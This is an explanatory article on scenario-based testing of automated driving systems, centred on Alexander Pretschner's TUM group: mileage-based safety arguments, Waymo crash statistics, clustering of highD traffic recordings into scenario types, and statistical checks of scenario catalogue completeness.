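# Alexander Pretschner's work on scenario-based testing of automated and autonomous driving systems

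## Why is driving many kilometres not enough to show that an automated car is safe?

In scenario-based testing, testers put the software that drives a car through a chosen set of traffic situations, mostly in simulation, and judge how it behaves in each. Alexander Pretschner, professor of software and systems engineering at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), has published on the method since 2018 with Florian Hauer, Tabea Schmidt, Nicola Kolb and others. Bernd Holzmüller of the German company ITK Engineering joined them for part of the work, and Hauer wrote the doctoral thesis *On Scenario-Based Testing of Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021).

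Pretschner's group starts from the claim that real test drives alone cannot show that automated driving software is safe. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) take this claim from earlier statistical work and build their method on it. The claim is older than any large driverless fleet, so it needs checking against those fleets' safety records.

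### One lane change, from words to a single test

Hauer and colleagues use a lane change as their example. On a two-lane motorway, the ego vehicle (the car that the software drives) follows another car, then moves into a gap between two cars in the neighbouring lane. A lane change is a scenario type, meaning a recurring kind of traffic situation that people can describe in ordinary words. Other types include free drive, cut-in and emergency braking, and a list of such types is a scenario catalogue. Many engineers say "functional scenario" where the Munich group says "scenario type".

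A computer cannot run a scenario described only in words, so the tester next picks variables and gives each one a range. For the lane change, the variables might be the ego vehicle's speed (say 80 to 130 km/h), the speeds of the three other cars, and the length of the gap (say 20 to 80 metres). The result is a parameterised scenario, or "logical scenario". *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a list of parameters with value ranges V₁, …, Vₙ, so that it covers every point of the space V₁ × … × Vₙ. The tester can also add constraints or assign probabilities to the values.

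Choosing one value for every variable gives a concrete scenario, with values such as 110 km/h for the ego vehicle, 90 km/h for the car ahead and 45 metres for the gap between them. A tester can run this scenario as a single test once there is a rule for passing or failing it. Eight variables with only ten values each already give a hundred million concrete scenarios of this one type, which is far too many to run them all.

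Scenarios have to be run in a closed-loop simulation. At each time step, the simulator sends the driving system the positions of surrounding objects, the system steers or brakes, the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly, and the simulated drivers around it respond. For example, if the ego vehicle pulls out late, the car behind the gap may already have closed it. Replaying a recording would not work, because the recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle. Engineers call such closed-loop tests "X-in-the-loop" testing, where X may be a model of the system, its finished software or the actual hardware. The results depend on how well the simulator imitates sensors, vehicles and other drivers, which is not a concern in test drives on real roads.

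### The mileage argument

So why not simply drive on real roads? In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far one would have to go. Let F be the chance that a vehicle fails in any given mile, and R = 1 − F the chance that it does not. The chance of n miles in a row without failure is Rⁿ. If a vehicle has in fact driven n miles without failure, one can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives

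n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For rare failures, ln(R) is close to −F, so the required distance is about −ln(1 − C) / F. At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so as a rule of thumb the car must drive three times the average distance between failures without a failure.

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher, which is about 275 million miles, or 440 million kilometres. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, their formula for imperfect vehicles would raise the distance to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would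 require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take longer if the cars were safer.

The number of miles needed depends heavily on what counts as a failure. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to demonstrate safety on either measure. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged this but warned that no real fleet would drive that far without a crash.

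Hauer and colleagues also cite a German figure of 6.61 billion kilometres, which Wachenfeld and Winner (2016) derived in *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles* from the average distance between two fatal accidents on German motorways. Hauer and colleagues describe it as the distance needed to meet at least one such accident. But the average distance between accidents is already the distance over which one expects to meet one, so the estimate presumably also includes a margin for statistical certainty. It assumes motorway driving only, uses human drivers' record as its benchmark and counts only fatal accidents. It is about fifteen times the American figure of 275 million miles, but the two figures concern different roads and so do not estimate the same quantity.

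Software updates are a bigger problem for a developer than the number of miles required. The formula assumes that R is the same for every mile, but R belongs to one particular version of the software. Suppose engineers make the car keep a larger safety distance. It may now decline a lane change that it used to make, and so get into situations that the old version never met. Strictly, the earlier miles are not evidence about the new version, and the count restarts from zero. Even a fleet that covered five million miles a week would need to drive for more than a year without a fatality for each release.

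In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher whose group had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argued that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles. Every vehicle is built with precautions that give some confidence in it before testing, and the sensible question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The same group has also studied how to carry evidence across a change in the car or its use. This approach seems right, and it means that a small, well-understood change should not require starting again from zero. But test driving alone is still not sufficient proof. The same researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand, which has to come from something other than the miles.

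### What driverless fleets have shown since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

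Outside researchers have checked part of this record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This step matters because companies have had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore.

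| Outcome | Waymo against human drivers | Driverless miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer | about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | 82% fewer | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo |
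| Deaths alone | too few miles for a result | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo |

For injuries, the sceptical reading of the mileage argument is out of date. Waymo's vehicles were in about 180 injury crashes, where the human benchmark predicts over a thousand, and in about three crashes with serious injury or death, where it predicts 58. These differences are too large to be due to chance. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention* supports this conclusion. It covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

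Waymo's cars appear to crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the difference is less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. Close agreement between the two analyses is not expected, because they count different kinds of crash over different years and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The results do not extend to other companies, whose crash rates cannot be calculated because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

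For deaths, the 2016 calculation still holds up rather well. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected if humans drove the distance Waymo has driven. An automated fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just reach the usual threshold of statistical evidence, and only if all those miles were treated as driven by a single, unchanging driver.

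Waymo pools the miles of successive software and hardware releases because splitting them would leave too little data in each part. That is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is not enough for deciding whether to release the next version, which has no crash record and can only get one after it is released. Driving conditions may also differ. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not motorways, and its cities get hardly any snow. The company is preparing to start in London and Munich, but none of the 271.3 million miles were driven in Europe.

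Waymo does not use the record to make that decision either. It judges beforehand whether a release is "safe enough" through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo said in September 2026 that its system "undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads". The crash statistics then serve as a check on that review. A good record gives some reason to trust the same process for the next release, and more reason if that release resembles the last. But the record supports trust in only one company's process, and it does little for a developer that has not yet put its first driverless car on the road.

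Waymo itself uses scenarios to assess how well its system avoids fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the system into the simulated situations. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If the simulation is faithful and the situations are well chosen, a few dozen of them can provide evidence about fatal crashes that hundreds of millions of miles of driving cannot yet provide.

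### The Munich method and its limits

The Munich group's method for choosing the right situations has four steps. First, testers draw up a scenario catalogue, either by hand from requirements, traffic rules and safety analyses, or by using an algorithm to group recorded drives. Second, they check whether the catalogue is complete, using a statistical calculation on recorded traffic, and extend it if it is not. This check is one half of a test ending criterion, a rule for deciding when enough has been tested. The other half is a check that each scenario type has had enough tests. Third, they generate concrete scenarios for the particular system and version, usually with a search algorithm that looks for demanding cases. Fourth, they judge the outcome against the safe operating envelope, the changing limits within which the vehicle's behaviour counts as safe, such as the safety distance to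 each neighbouring car. In a good test case, a correct system comes close to those limits and a faulty one crosses them.

On its project page, TUM presents scenario-based testing as a complement to real-world testing, and the second step cannot begin without recorded traffic. Kalra and Paddock also called extensive testing on public roads essential, so the dispute is about whether it is enough.

The group also does not think that scenario-based testing suits every kind of system. The method has spread from cars to ships and drones, where the engineers applying it have often never used it before. In *When to Apply Scenario-Based Testing to a New System Domain?* (2023), Kolb, Schmidt and colleagues, including Joachim Fröhlich and Pretschner, noted that earlier work had applied the method to one kind of system after another without saying what makes a system suitable or unsuitable. They set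 out general criteria, criteria about the system and criteria about its environment, with guiding questions to help practitioners decide whether the method would work in their field and whether it would be worthwhile. They are partly concerned that using the method where it does not belong can undermine its credibility elsewhere.

Scenario-based testing is an imperfect fit even for cars. Neurohr and colleagues point out that it often assumes a slight change in a parameter will change the outcome only slightly. For example, if the ego vehicle merges safely into gaps of 45 and 50 metres, the tester would like to conclude that a 47-metre gap is safe too. This assumption is often plausible for braking and steering, but much less so for the machine-learning software that recognises objects in camera images, because tiny changes in an image can make the software misclassify objects. A simulation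 that gives the driving system a perfect list of nearby cars cannot reveal this kind of failure, whichever gaps the tester chooses.

Traffic also changes after testing ends. New kinds of vehicle appear, legislators change the rules, and human drivers may learn to behave differently around automated cars. Neurohr and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor their vehicles throughout their working life and to keep updating the scenarios.

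## Where do the scenario types come from?

In industry, experts usually write the scenario catalogue by hand. Hauer and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that these experts work from requirements, functional specifications, safety analyses and traffic rules. If a motorway system is required to overtake, for example, the catalogue needs a lane change into a gap. A safety analysis of that lane change might add a car coming up fast from behind. The catalogue also depends on the country, because traffic rules differ. German drivers must keep to the rightmost lane where they can, but American drivers need not, so a car passing on the right is ordinary in the United States and exceptional in Germany. Experts add the remaining scenarios from experience.

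*Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien (Steuerungs-Typen) für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn* (2022), a report from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), seeks a complete description of the driving task on German motorways. The researchers assembled basic scenarios from building blocks, discussed them with experts and then detected them automatically in recorded traffic.

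Where the experts draw the lines between types affects which situations get tested. Testers run only a few tests of each type because they assume that all situations within it demand similar behaviour from the system. A situation outside every type is not tested, and if a type is too broad, the tests may miss some of the situations in it.

### Why not leave it to the experts?

Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2020) write in *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* that experts who catalogue scenario types by hand may overlook a type or divide up traffic according to a poor mental model. One expert might sort scenarios by manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes, and treat all lane changes as one type. Another might make a separate type for lane changes to the right in front of a car already in that lane.

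A poor mental model is probably the harder problem to notice, because a coarse list can look complete. For example, every lane change fits under "lane change". Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, add that there is no obvious criterion for whether an expert-written list is complete.

Recorded traffic can serve as a check, provided the analyst does not bring the same mental model to the data. Earlier researchers often did. In one case they gave the computer a feature for whether a scenario contained braking, so braking was bound to shape the groups. Some earlier methods could also handle only two cars, or only two-second clips. Hauer and colleagues wanted to compare whole recordings directly, with any number of cars, and derive the groups from the comparison. Grouping data without naming the groups beforehand is called clustering.

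### From recordings to clusters

They tried their method on highD, a public data set of drone footage from German motorways. They treated each car's trip across the camera's view as one recording, with that car as the ego vehicle. Trucks appeared only as other traffic.

Each recording consisted of the distances from the ego vehicle to the vehicles in eight positions around it: ahead and behind in its own lane, and ahead, alongside and behind in the lane on either side. For each position, Hauer and colleagues computed the distance along and across the road at every time step, which made 16 time series. They ignored vehicles more than 60 metres away and entered zero where a position was empty. A recording had 200 to 300 time steps, or roughly ten seconds, depending on the car's speed.

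The next step is z-normalisation. From every value x in a series, the program subtracts the series' mean μ and divides the result by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

This removes the absolute distances and keeps the shape of the curve, so a gap that shrinks steadily from 50 to 30 metres gives the same curve as one that shrinks steadily from 30 to 10. This is useful because a scenario type should capture the kind of event and leave the exact distances to the variables. But the size of the change also disappears, so a gap that shrinks steadily by one metre gives the same curve, although few drivers would call it the same event.

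The program then compares the curves by dynamic time warping, which measures how much two series differ after stretching them in time to match as well as possible. Here are three short series of gaps to the car ahead, in tens of metres and without normalisation to keep the numbers simple:

- A: 3, 3, 2, 1
- B: 3, 2, 1, 1
- C: 1, 2, 3, 3

In both A and B the ego vehicle approaches the car ahead, but in B it starts one step earlier. A step-by-step comparison gives a distance of |3 − 3| + |3 − 2| + |2 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 2. Dynamic time warping can match one value with several consecutive values in the other series, as long as it keeps the order and matches the first values with each other and the last values with each other. It matches both 3s in A with the single 3 in B, the 2 with the 2, and the 1 in A with both 1s in B, so the distance is 0. In C the gap grows, and the distance from A is 6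 even with dynamic time warping. The technique also works on series of different lengths, which matters here because fast cars cross the camera's view in fewer time steps.

The program makes this comparison for every pair of recordings and each of the 16 series. With 346 recordings, there are almost 60,000 pairs and about 955,000 comparisons. Each recording gets a row of 346 × 16 = 5,536 numbers, which give its distance from every recording in the set. Nothing in the row refers to braking or lane changes. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of recordings, so a data set a hundred times larger would need ten thousand times as many.

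Rescaling puts every column of the table on a scale from 0 to 1, so that no single comparison outweighs the others. Many columns rise and fall together, so principal component analysis can replace them with fewer combined columns. Hauer and colleagues needed only 15 of these to keep 95% of the variation. Finally, k-means sorts the recordings into k clusters. It places k centres among the recordings, then repeatedly assigns each recording to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its recordings, until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering, a common alternative, gave very similar results.

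### Two types or fifty-seven?

K-means requires choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance. A common guide is the silhouette score. For each recording, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster, and b its average distance to the recordings in the nearest other cluster. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Hauer and colleagues calculated the score for every possible k, and it was highest at k = 2 on both roads they studied.

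On a two-lane road, a car in the right lane can have neighbours to its left but none to its right, and the reverse holds in the left lane. The data therefore divides most cleanly by lane, and a car that changes lanes goes into the group for the lane where it spent more time. This division describes the data correctly but is useless as a scenario catalogue, because lane changes don't get a group of their own. No other number of groups stood out, because the scores were similar over a wide range of k.

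Hauer and colleagues therefore switched to inertia, the sum of the squared distances between the recordings and their cluster centres. Inertia falls as k grows and reaches zero when every recording has its own cluster, so its minimum can't be used to choose k. They looked for the "elbow" in the curve, the point after which more clusters bring little improvement, and used the existing Kneedle algorithm to find it. Then they inspected every cluster by hand and described the scenario type that most of its recordings shared.

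| | Two-lane road | Three-lane road |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 346 | 414 |
| Clusters at the elbow | 57 | 78 |
| Distinct types after manual inspection | 38 | 67 |
| Average recordings per cluster | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The types can be specific. In one of the 57 clusters, the ego vehicle drives in the left lane with a car behind it, passes another car in the right lane, and then moves into the right lane ahead of that car. The lane change appears in the data as a jump in the sideways distances.

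There are fewer types than clusters because some types are much more common than others, and k-means splits a common type into several clusters. A smaller k would remove some of these duplicates, but it would probably also merge rare types, which an expert is most likely to have missed, into common ones.

The same 346 recordings yielded two types by one standard criterion, 57 by another, and 38 when people read the clusters. I don't think data alone can determine the number. Choosing it means deciding how much two recordings may differ and still count as the same type, and the right answer depends on what the catalogue is for. Hauer and colleagues criticise earlier studies for sorting encounters between two cars into only four or ten clusters. One of these clusters held encounters at crossings, although cars can interact there in many different ways. Hauer and colleagues don't claim to know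 the right level of detail, but they call for more research on it because it strongly affects which tests follow and how the system is judged. A finer catalogue also takes more recorded driving to check for completeness.

### What the recordings leave out

The test data covered a straight, 420-metre stretch of motorway without ramps, so no clustering method could have found a car merging from a slip road in it. In 2019, Hauer and colleagues had warned against collecting data on a single straight stretch of ten kilometres. The highD experiment is therefore best read as a demonstration of the method, not as a catalogue of motorway scenario types.

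The same limit applies to anything missing from the time series. The 16 series contain no weather data, so the clusters cannot separate a lane change in rain from one in sunshine unless rain also changes the distances between cars. Hauer and colleagues accept that the choice of series and the eight-car model are a mental model, but argue that it is a minimal one. This seems fair for the clustering itself, but it is less true of the final lists, because people decided which clusters described the same type. The experiment also did not compare the results with an expert's catalogue, so it did not test whether clustering finds types that experts overlook.

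The group hoped to automate the interpretation of clusters with a traffic model that would improve over time. Such a model might report a lane change whenever a car's sideways position passes a threshold, but somebody has to write that rule, which reintroduces the expert's mental model. *Automatic Evaluation of Automatically Derived Semantic Scenario Instance Descriptions* (Kolb, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem by automatically checking the quality of descriptions generated for recorded scenarios. Several methods already generated such descriptions, but few of their developers had systematically checked the quality, which left that work to people. Kolb and colleagues demonstrated their automated check on recordings from an intersection.

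Given these limits, Hauer and colleagues recommend deriving the types both by hand and automatically. Pretschner and colleagues explain that comparing the two catalogues can expose gaps in either. A cluster that matches nothing on the experts' list may be a type they missed. The recordings cover too few situations if no cluster contains a type the experts listed, such as merging from a slip road.

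They also expect recorded drives to help them choose the variables for each type, for instance by indicating whether a wet road matters for the test, provided the recordings include the state of the road. The ranges of the variables need checking too. For example, a lane-change scenario with speeds from 80 to 130 km/h is too narrow if drivers regularly change lanes at 60 km/h. The group took up the problem of variables and their ranges in *Data-Driven Assessment of Parameterized Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kolb, Hauer and colleagues, 2022).

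### Putting expert knowledge back in

More recent work has moved away from minimising expert knowledge. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026) also uses highD but changes where a scenario begins. In the Munich experiment, the edge of the camera's view determined this, so a recording could start halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre. Roßberg and colleagues start a scenario when the ego vehicle's behaviour changes, which they detect with hand-written rules. For example, mild acceleration counts only if it lasts four seconds, but stronger acceleration counts after one second.

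To test the rules, they labelled the trips of 100 vehicles by hand and found 119 changes of behaviour. The rules detected 109 of these and raised 38 false alarms. A neural network trained on the recordings without labels detected 86 and raised 199 false alarms.

They then had a neural network sort 16,768 lane-change scenarios into 64 clusters, a number they set in advance. That is more clusters for lane changes alone than Hauer and colleagues had for all traffic on the two-lane road, which again shows how much the level of detail is a matter of choice. To test whether the clusters captured what mattered, Roßberg and colleagues added to 50 scenarios a distant car that had no influence on the ego vehicle. The scenarios should have stayed in their clusters, but only 7% did. They then trained the network to also predict the ego vehicle's change of behaviour and a score for how strongly each neighbouring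 car affects the ego vehicle. After this training, 57% of the scenarios stayed in their clusters.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge is indispensable when data are limited. Their results slightly overstate the improvement, because they had added exactly the kind of car that the influence score trains the network to discount. The result also does not carry over directly to the Munich method, which compares recordings differently and drops every car beyond 60 metres. But that cut-off is also expert knowledge, and it deals with much the same problem.

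Braun (2025), in *Manövergestütztes Testen für das durchgängige Erstellen, Auswählen und Ausführen von Testszenarien*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, goes further in this direction. Braun describes each scenario by the manoeuvres of its road users, which a program identifies in the recordings. Engineers can read these descriptions directly and also use them to run the tests in simulation. Braun uses a similarity measure based on the manoeuvres to cluster the scenarios and select representative tests. Braun tried this on several weeks of traffic at an intersection in Mannheim, where traffic is much messier than on a straight motorway.

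Comparing a hand-written catalogue with an automatic one is useful because the two are unlikely to have the same gaps. If the automatic method begins with the experts' own list of manoeuvres, the catalogues are less independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence, and both could miss a manoeuvre that nobody thought to define.

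## Has every scenario type been found?

Two catalogues can both lack the same scenario type, and somebody can always think of another, so the search has no natural end. Hauer and colleagues mention kangaroos as an example of how a single unfamiliar object on the road may be enough to give a driving system trouble. In their 2019 paper, they therefore look for a stopping rule. It covers only the first half of the test ending criterion, whether all the scenario types in real traffic are known, and not whether each has been tested enough.

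The rule is based on the idea that a common scenario type should turn up in a large enough set of recordings. The task is to calculate how large the set has to be.

### Scenario types as football stickers

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many purchases it takes to complete a set of football stickers when a collector buys them one at a time. Here the stickers are scenario types, and each purchase is a scenario sample, meaning one stretch of recorded driving that has been assigned to a type.

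Suppose a catalogue has three scenario types: following another car (70% of samples), overtaking (20%) and cut-in (10%). The chance of seeing no cut-in in n samples is 0.9ⁿ. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing all three types, and nearly all of the remaining 5% is the risk of missing the cut-in.

That only measures how long it takes to encounter types already in the catalogue. Hauer and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p_new and shrink the other probabilities in proportion, so the total is still 1. With p_new = 0.05, the three known types drop to 66.5%, 19% and 9.5%, and the number of samples needed rises from 29 to 60.

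For longer catalogues, they use a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the program draws types at random until every type has appeared, and records the number of draws. It uses the variation in this number over the first 1,000 runs to calculate how many runs it needs to bring the standard error of the average below 1%. The result is S, the smallest number of draws by which a fraction τ of the runs had a complete set.

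The developer then compares S with R, the number of samples already collected. If R is larger than S and the hypothetical type has not appeared, the catalogue counts as complete for the chosen p_new and τ. Otherwise, recording continues.

### Four catalogues, three of them invented

Hauer and colleagues tried the calculation on four sets of probabilities. They made up three of them and based the other, a city catalogue with six types, on American traffic recordings. These are the results for τ = 0.99, with a simple formula in the last row for comparison:

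| Catalogue | Known types | Rarest known type | S at p_new = 0.001 | S at p_new = 0.0001 | S at p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, R = 1,000 | 15 | 0.025 | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| Motorway, R = 50,000 | 45 | 0.003 | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| City, R = 1,000 (from recordings) | 6 | 0.0019 | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, R = 50,000 | 30 | 0.0001 | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |
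| −ln(1 − τ) / p_new | | | 4,605 | 46,052 | 460,517 |

The motorway catalogue has 45 types, and the developer has 50,000 samples. The catalogue passes for p_new = 0.0001, which requires 46,561 samples. For p_new = 0.00001, the developer needs 512,982, about ten times what it has, and must keep recording.

Most of the table can be worked out without a simulation. The chance of having seen a type with probability p after S samples is very nearly 1 − e^(−pS), and multiplying these chances for all types gives a close approximation to the chance of a complete set. If p_new is much smaller than the other probabilities, the known types will almost certainly have appeared by the time the new one does, so only its factor matters. Setting 1 − e^(−p_new·S) equal to τ gives

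S ≈ −ln(1 − τ) / p_new.

This is the mileage formula again, with an undiscovered scenario type in place of a failure.

The formula fails for the 30-type city catalogue unless p_new is very small. Fifteen of the catalogue's types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so at p_new = 0.001 most of the waiting is for types the developer already knows. Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known types does not seem to affect S. That holds as long as p_new is well below the probability of every known type. They consider such a value the natural choice because a more common type should have turned up already.

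The two motorway figures for p_new = 0.00001 are about 11% higher than the formula gives. This cannot be chance, because the results varied by only about 1% over 30 repetitions. A p_new of 0.000009 would produce almost exactly these figures, so an input error may explain the difference, which the paper does not discuss. The 45-type catalogue still fails if about 460,000 samples are needed instead of 512,982.

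The invented catalogues are also a poor model of how developers discover types. Hauer and colleagues present the 45-type catalogue as a later stage of the 15-type one. But each of the 30 added types has a probability of at least 0.003, so together they make up at least 9% of traffic and should have accounted for about 90 of the first 1,000 samples. Hauer and colleagues concede that the made-up distributions could be far from reality. This does not affect the calculation of S, but the experiment cannot show how quickly new types stop appearing in real recordings.

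### What does 99% mean here?

Hauer and colleagues conclude from the 45-type case that, with a probability of 99%, there is no undiscovered type with a probability of 0.0001 or more. This claims slightly more than their calculation shows, which is that such a type, if it existed, would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the 46,561 samples. The chance that an unseen type exists also depends on how plausible it was before sampling. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that one such type was missing should still put the chance at about 8% after not seeing it in those samples.

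The calculation also adds only one hypothetical type. If there were a hundred, each with a probability of 0.0001, any given type would have only a 0.7% chance of being absent from 50,000 samples, but the chance that at least one was absent would be about 50%.

Types rarer than p_new are a bigger worry, because the rule ignores each of them no matter how many there are. The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined share of traffic that belongs to unseen types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 20 types appear exactly once in 50,000 samples, the estimate is 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or about one sample in 2,500. Together, the unseen types would then be four times as frequent as the p_new of 0.0001 for which the catalogue passed, even if each one is much rarer than p_new.

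Suppose a thousand rare scenario types each have a probability of 0.00001, so that together they make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 samples, a developer would have seen about 390 of them, including about 300 exactly once. The estimated share of traffic made up of unseen types is then 300 / 50,000, or 0.6%. This matches the actual share, since the roughly 610 types still missing make up about 0.6% of traffic.

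In the invented 45-type catalogue, even the rarest type would appear about 150 times in 50,000 samples. No type would appear just once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Real recordings can look very different, as a Karlsruhe experiment described below shows. A developer who uses the Munich rule should also report the Good–Turing estimate, which needs no extra data.

### Samples that are not independent

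The coupon collector's problem assumes that samples are independent, which Hauer and colleagues name as a limitation. Consecutive samples from a traffic jam are much alike. In drone recordings, if every car in view serves as the ego vehicle in turn, the same manoeuvre can appear as one driver's lane change and another's cut-in. If samples came in groups of ten that were practically identical, 50,000 of them would be equivalent to about 5,000 independent samples. At τ = 0.99, that is enough only for scenario types with a probability of about 0.0009 or more.

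Where the samples come from matters just as much. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types that are common in the mountains. A probability of 0.0001 applies only to the recorded traffic. The developer could run the check separately for each kind of region, but would then need S samples from each.

The check also requires that a recording can count as "none of these", so that a new type is recognised when it appears. For the six-type city catalogue, researchers defined the types by hand and assigned all their data to them, which, as Hauer and colleagues point out, prevented the discovery of new types. R then keeps growing, and the catalogue eventually passes the check even if types are missing. The k-means clustering in the group's highD experiment has a similar weakness, because it puts every recording into some cluster.

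### How rare is rare enough?

Hauer and colleagues treat p_new and τ as given and admit that suitable values are hard to choose in advance. Converting probabilities into distances helps. If a sample is one trip along the 420-metre stretch of motorway in highD, a type with a probability of 0.0001 occurs about once every 4,200 kilometres. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year would meet it roughly three times a year, so it is not very unusual. A developer can also use the formula in reverse to report which types the existing data would have revealed. For 50,000 samples and τ = 0.99, these are types that occur at least once in about 10,900 samples.

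Ries's doctoral thesis, *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2024), draws on the safety standard ISO 26262 for a threshold. The standard sorts situations into classes by how often they occur, and developers may leave out the rarest class. For the others, the required level of safety also depends on how severe the harm could be and how well people could control the situation. Considering harm makes sense, since a rare type that kills people matters more than a common one that causes minor damage. But a threshold for single types again doesn't show how much all the types below it add up to.

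Very rare scenario types still require an enormous amount of data. To have a 95% chance of recording a type as rare as a fatal crash in the United States, vehicles would have to drive 440 million kilometres, the same distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for test drives.

But recorded traffic, unlike test miles, can serve every later version of the software, and other manufacturers too. Collecting it doesn't require an automated car. Ries used sensors on a mast at a single junction and obtained 105,704 driving sequences in a month. Each sequence covers one vehicle's trip across the junction and the other road users near it. Experts can also add a scenario type to the list without a recording, such as a driver going the wrong way on a motorway. That leaves the rare types that nobody has recorded or thought of.

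The reply is weaker where automated cars change the traffic around them. If an automated car waits longer for a gap than a human would, impatient drivers may overtake it in ways that are rare in the recordings. The developer then has to add recordings of the automated cars themselves, and those recordings do depend on the software version.

### Does the catalogue describe what was recorded?

Other researchers have measured different things under similar names. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, presented at the same conference, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the distance needed for test drives into a number of scenarios, which was about ten times what developers could feasibly simulate. Their calculation concerned the amount of testing, and they listed representative scenario catalogues among the things still missing.

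de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, looked for recorded traffic that a catalogue fails to describe. They took ten scenario types, which they call categories, and found over 200,000 examples in highD. They then calculated four measures:

- *Tags.* Each tag marks a feature, such as a truck nearby or a car alongside on the left. The measure checks whether every combination of tag and type occurs at least n times. With 18 tags, coverage was complete for n = 10.
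- *Time.* At least one scenario type applied to about 75% of the recorded moments.
- *Road users.* This is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and at most 10 metres ahead.
- *Road users over time.* This also checks whether a vehicle plays its part during the whole time it is nearby.

The missing 25% of the time was harmless, because either no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a type for driving with no car ahead would bring the figure to 100%. Still, the Munich rule lacks this kind of check, which can expose recordings that fit no type but cannot find anything the recordings do not contain. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that two very broad types, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would cover every moment. They distinguish coverage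 from completeness, which concerns missing details, and leave measuring completeness to future work.

### Finer types need more data

A broad catalogue passes the Munich check easily too. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested how much the level of detail matters. They had a neural network sort three-second scenarios from highD into three catalogues of different sizes, and calculated S for each at τ = 0.95:

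| Types in the catalogue | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

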